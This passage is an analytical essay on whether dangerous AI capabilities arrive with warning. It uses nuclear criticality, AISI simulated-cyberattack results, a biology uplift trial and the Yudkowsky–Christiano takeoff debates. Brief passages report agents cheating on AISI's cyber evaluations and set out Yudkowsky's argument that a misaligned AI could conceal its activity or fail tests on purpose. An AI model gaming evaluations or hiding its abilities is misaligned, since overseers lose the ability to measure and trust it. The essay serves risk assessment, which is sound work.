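Nuclear weapons seem to be the clearest historical case of a smooth change with a sudden result. If each neutron in a chain reaction produces k new neutrons on average, one neutron has an average of kᵍ descendants after g generations. After 1,000 generations, that is about 0.00004 if k is 0.99 and about 21,000 if k is 1.01. If the material never ran out, the chance of a chain continuing forever would be exactly zero when k is 1 or less and positive when k is greater than 1. This is a phase change in the strict sense, and the critical value of k is 1 whatever the size of the system.

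Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that criticality had very little to do with the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight. By 1945, the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace attributes the jump to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy, which have very different natural scales and no source of energy between them. Chemical explosives also depend on chain reactions, so chain reactions were not new.

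A possible objection is that criticality prevented weak nuclear weapons from filling the gap. Grace replies that scientists discovered fission only in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that producing enough fissile material was also part of the necessary progress. Another objects to choosing the time window and the measure to suit a conclusion.

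Grace's calculation is convincing about the size of the jump. But criticality may still have affected how the weapon appeared to outsiders, because an assembly just below the critical point produces no small explosion that would let anyone see how close it was. Criticality explains this absence of partial successes much better than it explains the size of the jump.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has also looked for other jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived compared with the previous trend. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it departs clearly from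 a well-established trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty contained a discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 contained at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events, including the arrival of nuclear weapons, caused all the large and robust discontinuities, which accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, classes 12 of 50 technologies as big discontinuities, but its author guesses that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts examined.

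The results also depend on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The weight of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows six discontinuities if earlier growth is assumed to be steady, but none if it is assumed to have been accelerating along a particular curve. Most of the trends record the best performance anyone achieved, such as the tallest building or the fastest crossing, rather than how reliably people could repeat it. The image-recognition trend comes closest to measuring reliability, because it tracks the share of pictures that a program labels wrongly. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in that trend when AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, won the 2012 competition, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of data for comparison.

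### When does an improvement become useful?

A product can become useful suddenly even though its reliability improves smoothly. Chip factories provide a simple example, separate from whether the design is correct. Dust and other flaws ruin some copies of a good design. If flaws fall independently and any one of them spoils a chip, the share of working chips, called the *yield*, is

exp(−area × defect density).

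This is the formula for an unchecked chain, with the average number of flaws per chip in place of ne, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% takes the same 22-fold reduction. Suppose a large chip has an area of 4 square centimetres, costs $100 to make whether it works or not, and sells for $300. At 0.30 flaws per square centimetre, 30% of chips work and each working chip costs $332. At 0.25 flaws, 37% work and each costs $272. Reducing the flaws by a sixth makes the chip profitable, although the yield rises by only seven percentage points. The threshold comes from the selling price, and a factory can soften it by selling chips with a faulty section switched off.

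More often, a jump in performance comes long before reliable use. By AI Impacts' measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought more than 2,000 years of progress in message speed. It failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was also a large discontinuity, but regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the North Atlantic began twenty years later. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, so readers would still have experienced the change over decades.

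Customers usually wait for a technology to become dependable and cheap, but states at war may not. AI Impacts finds no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for their cost than conventional explosives, but the United States used one against a city three weeks after the first test.

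## What does the evidence from dangerous multi-step work show?

People who want to do harm may try long before they can succeed reliably, so rare and partial successes matter more in dangerous work than in most engineering. Evidence about such work is scarce, because testers can't build a weapon to find out how often an AI system's design would work. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because testers can safely let an AI agent attack a simulated network and record how far it gets.

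### How far do agents get in a 32-step attack?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An AI agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported six completions out of ten for a later version of Mythos Preview and three out of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far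 behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported two out of ten for GPT-5.5.

Scores kept rising over the summer. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most capable had finished six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI lets anyone download, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts.

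These figures make it possible to test the simple chain model. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that an attempt ends at the first step the agent can't complete. The chance of completing at least i steps is then pⁱ, and the average number of completed steps is the sum of those chances:

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p).

An average of 16 steps implies a per-step reliability, p, of about 0.953, and an agent that reliable would finish about 22% of its attempts. A completion rate of 30% implies a p of 0.963, and a rate of 60% implies 0.984. The table compares the completion rate implied by each average with the actual rate.

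| Model | Average steps | Completion rate implied by the average | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, mid-2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

In every row, the completion rate is below the prediction. Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, since an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But across the first three rows, the models completed four of 30 attempts, when the predicted rates imply about nine. If those rates were exact, four or fewer completions would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

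The failed attempts also got further than would be expected with a constant error rate. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. If all steps were equally hard, failures would be at least as common early in the chain as late, so the expected average for failed attempts would be at most 15.5 steps. At a completion rate of 30%, it would be about 12.

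### A few hard steps, or a steady risk?

Hard steps in the second half of the chain would explain both results. The technology news site TechInformed notes that the later of the 32 steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, another model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 may have hit a hard step, but AISI says it can't tell from such a record whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or was unable to sustain a long plan.

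Suppose an agent is 99% reliable on 29 of the steps and 74% reliable on the other three. It would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising its reliability on those three steps alone to 93% would double that to 60%. The threshold would still be fairly gradual, because a task that can fail only at three equally hard steps has a transition width of about 16, compared with 22 for a long chain. But testers who estimated p from the 29 ordinary steps would expect the agent to finish 72% of its attempts, even when it actually finished 30%.

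An attempt can also end because the agent runs out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, and expects that larger budgets would take it further. In this test, p is the chance that the agent gets past a step before the budget ends, including any retries, rather than the chance that it avoids a single fatal error. Giving the same model a larger budget could therefore raise p.

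Between the two versions of Mythos Preview, completions rose from three in ten attempts to six, which corresponds to a fall in the step error rate from 3.7% to 1.6%. The error rate slightly more than halved without a new model release. But ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version is better. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still be ahead by at least three completions about 13% of the time. Better evidence of a real gain is that the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

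Success on separate skills overstated success on the whole attack. AISI also has six self-contained cyber tasks that each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour of any task, an agent that finishes a 20-hour attack 60% of the time would complete an eight-hour task only 82% of the time. The whole attack seems to involve some difficulty that neither its length nor the separate tasks account for. The cause might be a few hard steps, or the need to carry information from one part of a network to another over a long attempt.

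### What changes when the network has defences?

The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no active defenders or defensive software, the testers built a route through it, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them.

A harder simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planned route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the simulation "to hold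 for a lot longer", according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

Of the results on dangerous work, this one looks most like a sharp threshold, but small samples exaggerate the jump. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in all 11 of 11 attempts about 5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 26% would fail all ten of ten attempts equally often. If GPT-5.6 Sol made about ten attempts, and if the attack behaved like an unchecked chain, a fivefold fall in the step error rate would be enough to explain the results. But the attack probably didn't behave that way, since AISI's technical report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), describes the agents forming hypotheses, testing them and repairing their own tools. Such error correction can narrow the transition, so an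 even smaller improvement might have been enough. The same pattern would also appear if the older model lacked a necessary skill altogether.

Successful runs also quickly became cheaper and shorter. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. Models of rework predict a similar drop just after an agent crosses the critical point, because its first successes involve the most repetition. However, a faster and cheaper model would also produce this drop, so it is only weak evidence for a critical point.

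Several conditions of the test favoured the attackers. Help Net Security lists the most important ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection but no security team to respond.
- It was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, relied on no cloud services.
- A mistake in the setup gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended.

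Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result is not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that it does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found agents cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a recorded success may not always reflect the skill that a test was meant to measure.

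Active defenders make AI attacks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), researchers let AI agents attack several simulated networks, some with up to 30 computers. The attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without opposition, and from 0% to 55% when other AI agents defended the networks. In one scenario, a defender running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 computers. In another, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed, and the attacker took over 45% fewer computers.

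Defenders can stop even a technically flawless attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, an agent that never made a technical mistake would finish only 19% of its attempts. To succeed more often, it would have to become harder to detect or take fewer steps, and defenders would be improving too.

Defenders also make retrying less useful. In a simulation without them, even an unreliable agent is likely to succeed if it can keep trying. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, 22 independent attempts would cost less than $2,000, and an agent that succeeds in one attempt in ten would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, the first failed attempt might lead the network's owners to fix the weakness that later attempts would need.

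### Why a real gain can be invisible at the end

Most tests in biology have measured whether AI models help people do laboratory work, rather than whether agents can do it alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, had only ordinary internet access. The other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

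The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. But the group with AI models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that access to a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped participants substantially or hindered them somewhat, but they probably did not triple the success rate on a typical task.

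A gain of that size would be very hard to detect in the main measure. If access to models had multiplied the rate of completing all three core tasks by 1.42, about seven people in the AI group would have completed them instead of about five, a difference smaller than the random variation between groups of this size. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they found, their trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

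The pooled analysis estimates that the chance of completing all three core tasks rose by a factor of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which is smaller than the gain on a typical task. If the tasks were independent, multiplying each success rate by 1.42 would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9, from 6.6% to 19%. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that success on one task is correlated with success on the others. If everyone who can do the hardest task can already do the other two, help with the easier tasks lets more people pass those but doesn't increase the number who complete all three.

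The pattern of gains in the trial fits this explanation. The clearest gain was on the core task that participants found easiest, where 69% succeeded with AI models and 55% without. On a second core task, the models often gave wrong answers, and far fewer people succeeded in either group. If the three success rates multiplied and only the easiest one had improved, the overall rate would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one more person in a group of 77.

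Counting intermediate steps gave a more sensitive measure, as it did in the simulated cyberattack. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. They estimate a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that access to models helped people get further. They ran this analysis after seeing that few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is also unclear how much the extra progress matters, because someone who gets further might finish with a few more months of work or might be stuck at the same hard task as everyone else.

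Tests done entirely on computers show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test with long-form answers, on which novices with and without models scored about the same. A developer relying on the computer tests would probably conclude that models had brought novices much closer to success in a laboratory than the trial suggests.

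Hands-on tests by developers have been too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, as rare and limited to either short tasks or ten or fewer people. If each of ten novices had a 6.6% chance of completing the work, there would be an even chance that none of them succeeded. A test of that size could therefore produce no successes with or without a model, even if the model doubled each novice's chances.

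The 2025 trial is also a poor guide to later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which would make success easier than starting from nothing. They also never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. But they had only four hours of training in using AI models, and those who used the models most did no better on the one task where the researchers checked. More practised users might have gained more.

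### When partial success is enough

In the laboratory trial, someone who completed two of the three core tasks had not produced a virus. Other dangerous work can do serious harm without fully succeeding. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. NTI, which works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, calls the biological programme a failure and the chemical attacks successful. The most detailed public study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with cult members and describes difficulties in both programmes.

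On 20 March 1995, the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the threshold chosen. Thirteen deaths is a small fraction of the possible harm from a weapon capable of killing thousands, but the attack was still lethal and had thousands of victims, so a model that scored it as zero would be badly wrong.

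Danzig explains the difference between the programmes by saying that biological work requires practical experience with living organisms, whereas people with the right training can do chemical work from written instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Hong and colleagues' trial gives some reason to doubt that practical skill is always the main barrier. The researchers had expected one core task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without AI models completed it.

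Partial success changes the arithmetic of the chain. If one mistake ruins a weapon, an attempt that averages ne mistakes (n steps with an error rate of e) works with probability exp(−ne). Suppose instead that each mistake removes a share f of the harm that remains. The average harm, as a fraction of the maximum, is then

exp(−f × ne).

If each mistake halves the harm, an agent that averages 4.6 mistakes per attempt produces a flawless weapon only 1% of the time, but its average attempt does 10% of the maximum harm. For average harm to rise from 10% to 90% of the maximum, the error rate must fall 22-fold, the same as in the all-or-nothing case, but this rise happens at error rates twice as high.

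The result is different for the chance of passing a fixed level of harm. Suppose each mistake halves the harm a weapon does, and 1% of the maximum would be a disaster. A weapon with six mistakes still does 1.6% of the maximum, and a seventh mistake takes it below 1%. The chance of a disaster therefore rises from 10% to 90% as the average number of mistakes falls from about 10.5 to 3.9, so the transition width is only a factor of 2.7. If a single mistake made the weapon harmless, the average would have to fall from 2.3 to 0.1. Tolerance for mistakes makes this kind of danger arrive earlier and more abruptly, because failure requires many independent mistakes instead of one. A vote among many copies works the same way.

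Nobody has measured f for a real weapon, and mistakes rarely matter equally. Some mistakes in Aum's biological programme may have been enough to make the whole effort fail. In the simulated cyberattack, an agent that stops at step 22 of 32 counts as a failure, but a real attacker at that point might already control enough machines to disrupt a company. The damage possible at each step depends on the network, so an average of 22 steps doesn't necessarily amount to two-thirds of the harm.

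Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures also did not dissuade the Aum cult from pursuing biological weapons. A group that keeps trying can be much more dangerous than you would expect from its success rate on a single attempt.

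## Would a dangerous level of reliability arrive with warning?

A group that needs many attempts to succeed will fail repeatedly first, and those failures might alert other people. Occasional successes by weaker AI systems might also serve as a warning. Researchers have argued for years about how much warning to expect. Some of them are discussing how smoothly an AI system's ability grows, and others how smoothly its effects grow.

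### Can steady progress have sudden results?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a dangerous level can arrive without warning. Apart from nuclear criticality, their main example is the human brain. According to the book's website, human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, but the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligence probably has at least one threshold. Nobody knows which change in the brain mattered, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar point.

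Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual change, had answered this argument in a 2018 essay. He wrote that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the things that make humans so powerful, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar argument and adds that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that evolution got from an ape to a human by adding fairly few genes, which suggests that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

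That reply makes a jump in general intelligence plausible, but it rests on one case with an unknown cause. It gives no reason to think that a steady fall in the step error rate, e, would cause a similar jump in technical design.

Some people who expect a sudden change rely on closer comparisons, such as chess. By their account, chess engines have gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 1985, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. A player's odds of winning rise tenfold with every 400 Elo points, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that would take about 15 years rather than ten. A jump in 2007, worth slightly more than five years of earlier progress in AI Impacts' record of chess programs, may explain the difference. If so, the change was quick partly because progress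 was uneven. The 763-point gap is also the same for weak and strong players, so the threshold is wide at every level of skill, and ten years is a long time in which to notice it.

The other comparison is with coding agents. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a moderately useful assistant, and by November, Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of a programmer's work. Over that period, the 50% time horizon that METR measured rose about fivefold. Under the curves that fit METR's data, or a constant hazard, the success rate on a task that the older model completed 10% of the time would have risen to between 30% and 63%, so the agents had covered only part of the transition. The change probably felt more sudden because an assistant that is usually wrong takes up more of a programmer's time than it saves. A person who wants one working weapon and can discard the failures has no such break-even point,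 and might find a system useful long before a programmer would.

### Do weaker versions have weaker effects?

Christiano's central claim is that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the common-sense version, which is that if you can build something impressive today, you could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. Christiano also states the claim as a prediction about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a one-year period.

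He gives two reasons in a later discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Valuable technology generally takes a lot of work, and the more valuable a result would be, the more people are already working towards it. People therefore rarely find a small idea with an enormous effect.

Yudkowsky accepts that earlier, weaker versions of a technology nearly always exist, but denies that their effects are proportionally weaker. He says that an almost critical nuclear pile existed one hour before the first critical one and produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not slower-flying aircraft.

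Christiano is right that there would be warning if the task is an unchecked chain of steps. When an agent succeeds half the time, an earlier agent with twice its error rate succeeds a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky is closer to the truth near a critical point in rework, where the earlier agent might never finish a large design.

Christiano's reasons also apply less well to dangerous work than to ordinary technology. AI Impacts uses similar reasoning about thresholds in payoff, such as a boat becoming good enough to reach the next island. Suppose guns were a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay for it, so value for money would rise smoothly even though bullet speed jumped. But this reasoning holds only if people are investing in the result. Respectable AI developers don't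 invest in making models better at designing weapons, and any gain there is a side effect of progress elsewhere. Christiano himself writes that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case, because developers work very hard on programming, and much of that skill carries over.

In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a large jump in AI progress, including arguments from human evolution and payoff thresholds, and found none convincing. It considers a jump little more likely in AI than in technologies generally, where such jumps are very rare, but calls the question open. The review covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't examine chains of steps, rework or voting.

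Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defends this use of base rates in the discussion with Christiano. If one technology in 20 had caused a jump, he would start at 5% for AI and change that figure only for a specific reason. Rob Bensinger, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that the physics of a new device doesn't depend on how earlier devices turned out. He says someone who knows that a shop is a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. Both would let the details of a technology override the base rate. Some of those details are available for dangerous design, such as whether anyone can retry the task and how often a repair causes new faults.

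### Do people fill in the gaps?

In a 2021 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a general reason to expect few thresholds in AI's impact. He argued that people will do whatever AI can't do yet, so when AI learns one more part of a job, the job improves a little instead of suddenly becoming possible. He thinks human culture was a sharp threshold because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from.

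Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He expects early AI to do one part of the work in businesses where humans do the rest, so he expects it to have little effect on economic output for a long time. He thinks the threshold comes when AI can bypass the human economy altogether. He is concerned about what happens after that point, which is later than the period Ngo's argument covers.

The 32-step simulated cyberattack illustrates how much human help could matter. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99% reliable on 29 steps and 74% reliable on the other three finishes 30% of its attempts alone. If an expert does the three hard steps with 99% reliability, the pair finishes 72%. To reach even 70% alone, the agent would have to cut its error rate on those steps twelvefold, which would take about 14 months if error rates halve every four months.

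Human help would therefore spread the danger over a longer period, as Ngo says, and skilled groups would become dangerous well before novices. But the first sign might be a successful attack by a skilled group. Also, if neither the group nor the AI system can do a necessary step, the project can't succeed until one of them learns it.

### MacAskill's criticism of the sudden-danger story

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a related objection from the philosopher William MacAskill's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely fast.) MacAskill thinks that large, sharp leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, and that the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and much stronger systems. During that period, people could learn what stronger systems will be like and use huge amounts of AI labour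 to make the next generation safe.

Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that practical power may not grow smoothly even if ability does. We can know that a trend will continue for a few years without knowing where on it a particular capability begins. He also says that the book's disaster story involves no sudden leap, since its AI system stops improving at around the human level. He argues that confidence in gradual change is unwise, noting that Christiano himself gave sudden change a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022, Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later lost.

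MacAskill and Bensinger are partly arguing about different things. MacAskill mostly denies that ability would leap over days or seconds, and he accepts that progress from automated AI research to superintelligence could take only months or years. His objection doesn't rule out a narrow transition in reliability, because that wouldn't require a leap in ability. But if he is right, somebody would probably have time to measure reliability as it approached the transition.

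In a comment under Bensinger's reply, MacAskill says his best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one. He also puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. Clara Collier, another critic of the book, similarly says in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she doesn't expect gradual progress to guarantee a good outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that speed makes no difference to whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but that thresholds matter because they leave less time to act. They write that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the journey.

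### Would anyone notice the failures?

An agent that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time fails 99 times, on average, before its first success. Those failures could give plenty of warning, but only if other people learn of them. A faulty design may never leave a private computer, a company that repels an intruder may tell nobody, and a weapon that has no effect may go unnoticed.

Suppose a group keeps trying until it succeeds. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and outsiders recognise each failure for what it is with probability q. The chance that they recognise at least one failure before the first success is

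q(1 − s) / (s + q(1 − s)).

| Success rate per attempt | Outsiders recognise 1% of failures | 5% of failures | 25% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

If the group rarely succeeds and outsiders recognise few of its failures, a warning before the first success is more likely than not when the share of failures recognised is higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Attempts with weak systems are therefore likely to give warning even if outsiders miss most failures, but somebody has to make those attempts. If nobody tries until the success rate is 50%, outsiders who recognise a quarter of failures get a warning before the first success only one time in five.

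Some groups would wait until success is likely because they expect to go to prison after one failure. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system with its own aims would likewise do nothing suspicious if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, but might act if it were certain of hiding everything. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who thinks a general can't stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but the general's good behaviour while he is weak shows little about what he will do once he can win. Such an AI system might also fail tests on purpose to hide its ability, a problem that doesn't arise with systems that make an honest effort.

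A warning also has to change what people do. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, citing how slowly vaccine production expanded during the Covid pandemic. He adds that a large disaster needn't follow a smaller one. An attack a tenth as bad didn't necessarily come a year before 11 September 2001, and the response to one would have been far less than a tenth as strong. MacAskill is more hopeful. He mildly favours faster AI progress at present, partly because he thinks society would recognise the danger earlier.

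### From 10% to 90% in weeks

How quickly the danger grows depends heavily on how many attempts someone can make. If error rates halve every four months, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts at an unchecked chain of steps rises from 10% to 90% in about ten weeks.

| Independent attempts | Transition width | Time, if errors halve every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
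|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 9 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 weeks |

Ten weeks is about the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the whole transition could happen between one model and the next. If AI research sped up three to five times, as MacAskill expects, and error rates fell that much faster too, the transition would take two to three and a half weeks.

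Retrying also removes most of the warning that weaker versions would give. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a single attempt would have succeeded 81% of the time four months earlier. But a group with a 90% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would have had only a 0.5% chance four months earlier.

The danger also comes earlier. When such a group reaches a 90% chance of at least one success, each attempt still succeeds only 0.23% of the time. A tester who ran the task ten times at that point would have a 98% chance of seeing no successes. The single-attempt success rate would take about another five and a half months to reach 10%.

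These figures assume that attempts are independent and have the same error rate. If the error rate varies widely between attempts, the transition can take as long as 18 months, even with 1,000 attempts. The figures also assume that nobody stops the group. If outsiders recognised 0.07% of failures, they would have an even chance of noticing at least one in 1,000 failed attempts. The ten-week transition is therefore mainly a danger where outsiders would notice almost no failures, as in work done entirely on a computer. Physical work is slower to repeat and harder to hide, so its transition should be longer and its warnings better.

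Rework could produce a fast transition even without retries. In the earlier example of a project with 100 initial faults, the width was 1.09 when all rework came from errors. At one halving every four months, the agent would cross that width in about two weeks. If most of the rework was unavoidable, crossing would take four and a half months. Nobody has measured which case is closer to a real dangerous project.

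### Safety levels and safety margins

Under developers' policies, reaching one capability level is supposed to give warning of the next. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical on 1 September. If error rates halve every four months, they fall by a factor of about 3.4 in seven months. An agent that completed an unchecked chain of steps 1% of the time in February would complete it 25% of the time in September. Steady progress could therefore explain the move from High to Critical, so the move is not evidence of a sharp threshold.

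Seven months is still a short time to design, test and install new safeguards, and the last part of the warning was much shorter. OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and confirmed that level 25 days later.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, the lower one for help with known weapons and the higher one for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that it has not reached the higher level. How much warning the lower level gives depends on how much harder novel work is. If novel work took twice as many steps of the same difficulty, the error rate would have to halve once more, which takes four months. If it took ten times as many, the gap would be about 13 months. If it also required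 a skill that known work doesn't, knowing when a model reached the lower level would help very little in predicting when one would reach the higher level.

A developer also has to allow for the time between tests. If it tests every three months and then needs three months to put safeguards in place, the error rate could fall by a factor of 2.8 over those six months. The developer therefore has to act while the error rate is still 2.8 times the dangerous level.

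For an unchecked 100-step task, that margin has very different consequences depending on who the attacker is:

- If the concern is a 10% chance of success on a single attempt, the dangerous error rate is 2.3% per step. The developer should act at about 6.4%, when the agent completes the whole task about once in 800 attempts.
- If the concern is a 10% chance within 1,000 attempts, the dangerous error rate is 8.8% per step. The developer should act at about 25%, when the agent completes the whole task less than once in a trillion attempts.

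No test of the whole task could trigger the second limit. If the developer tested monthly and already had safeguards in place, the margin would shrink to a factor of 1.2, and the developer could wait until the error rate fell to about 10%. At that error rate, the agent would still succeed only about once in 60,000 attempts.

### Would testing single steps give earlier notice?

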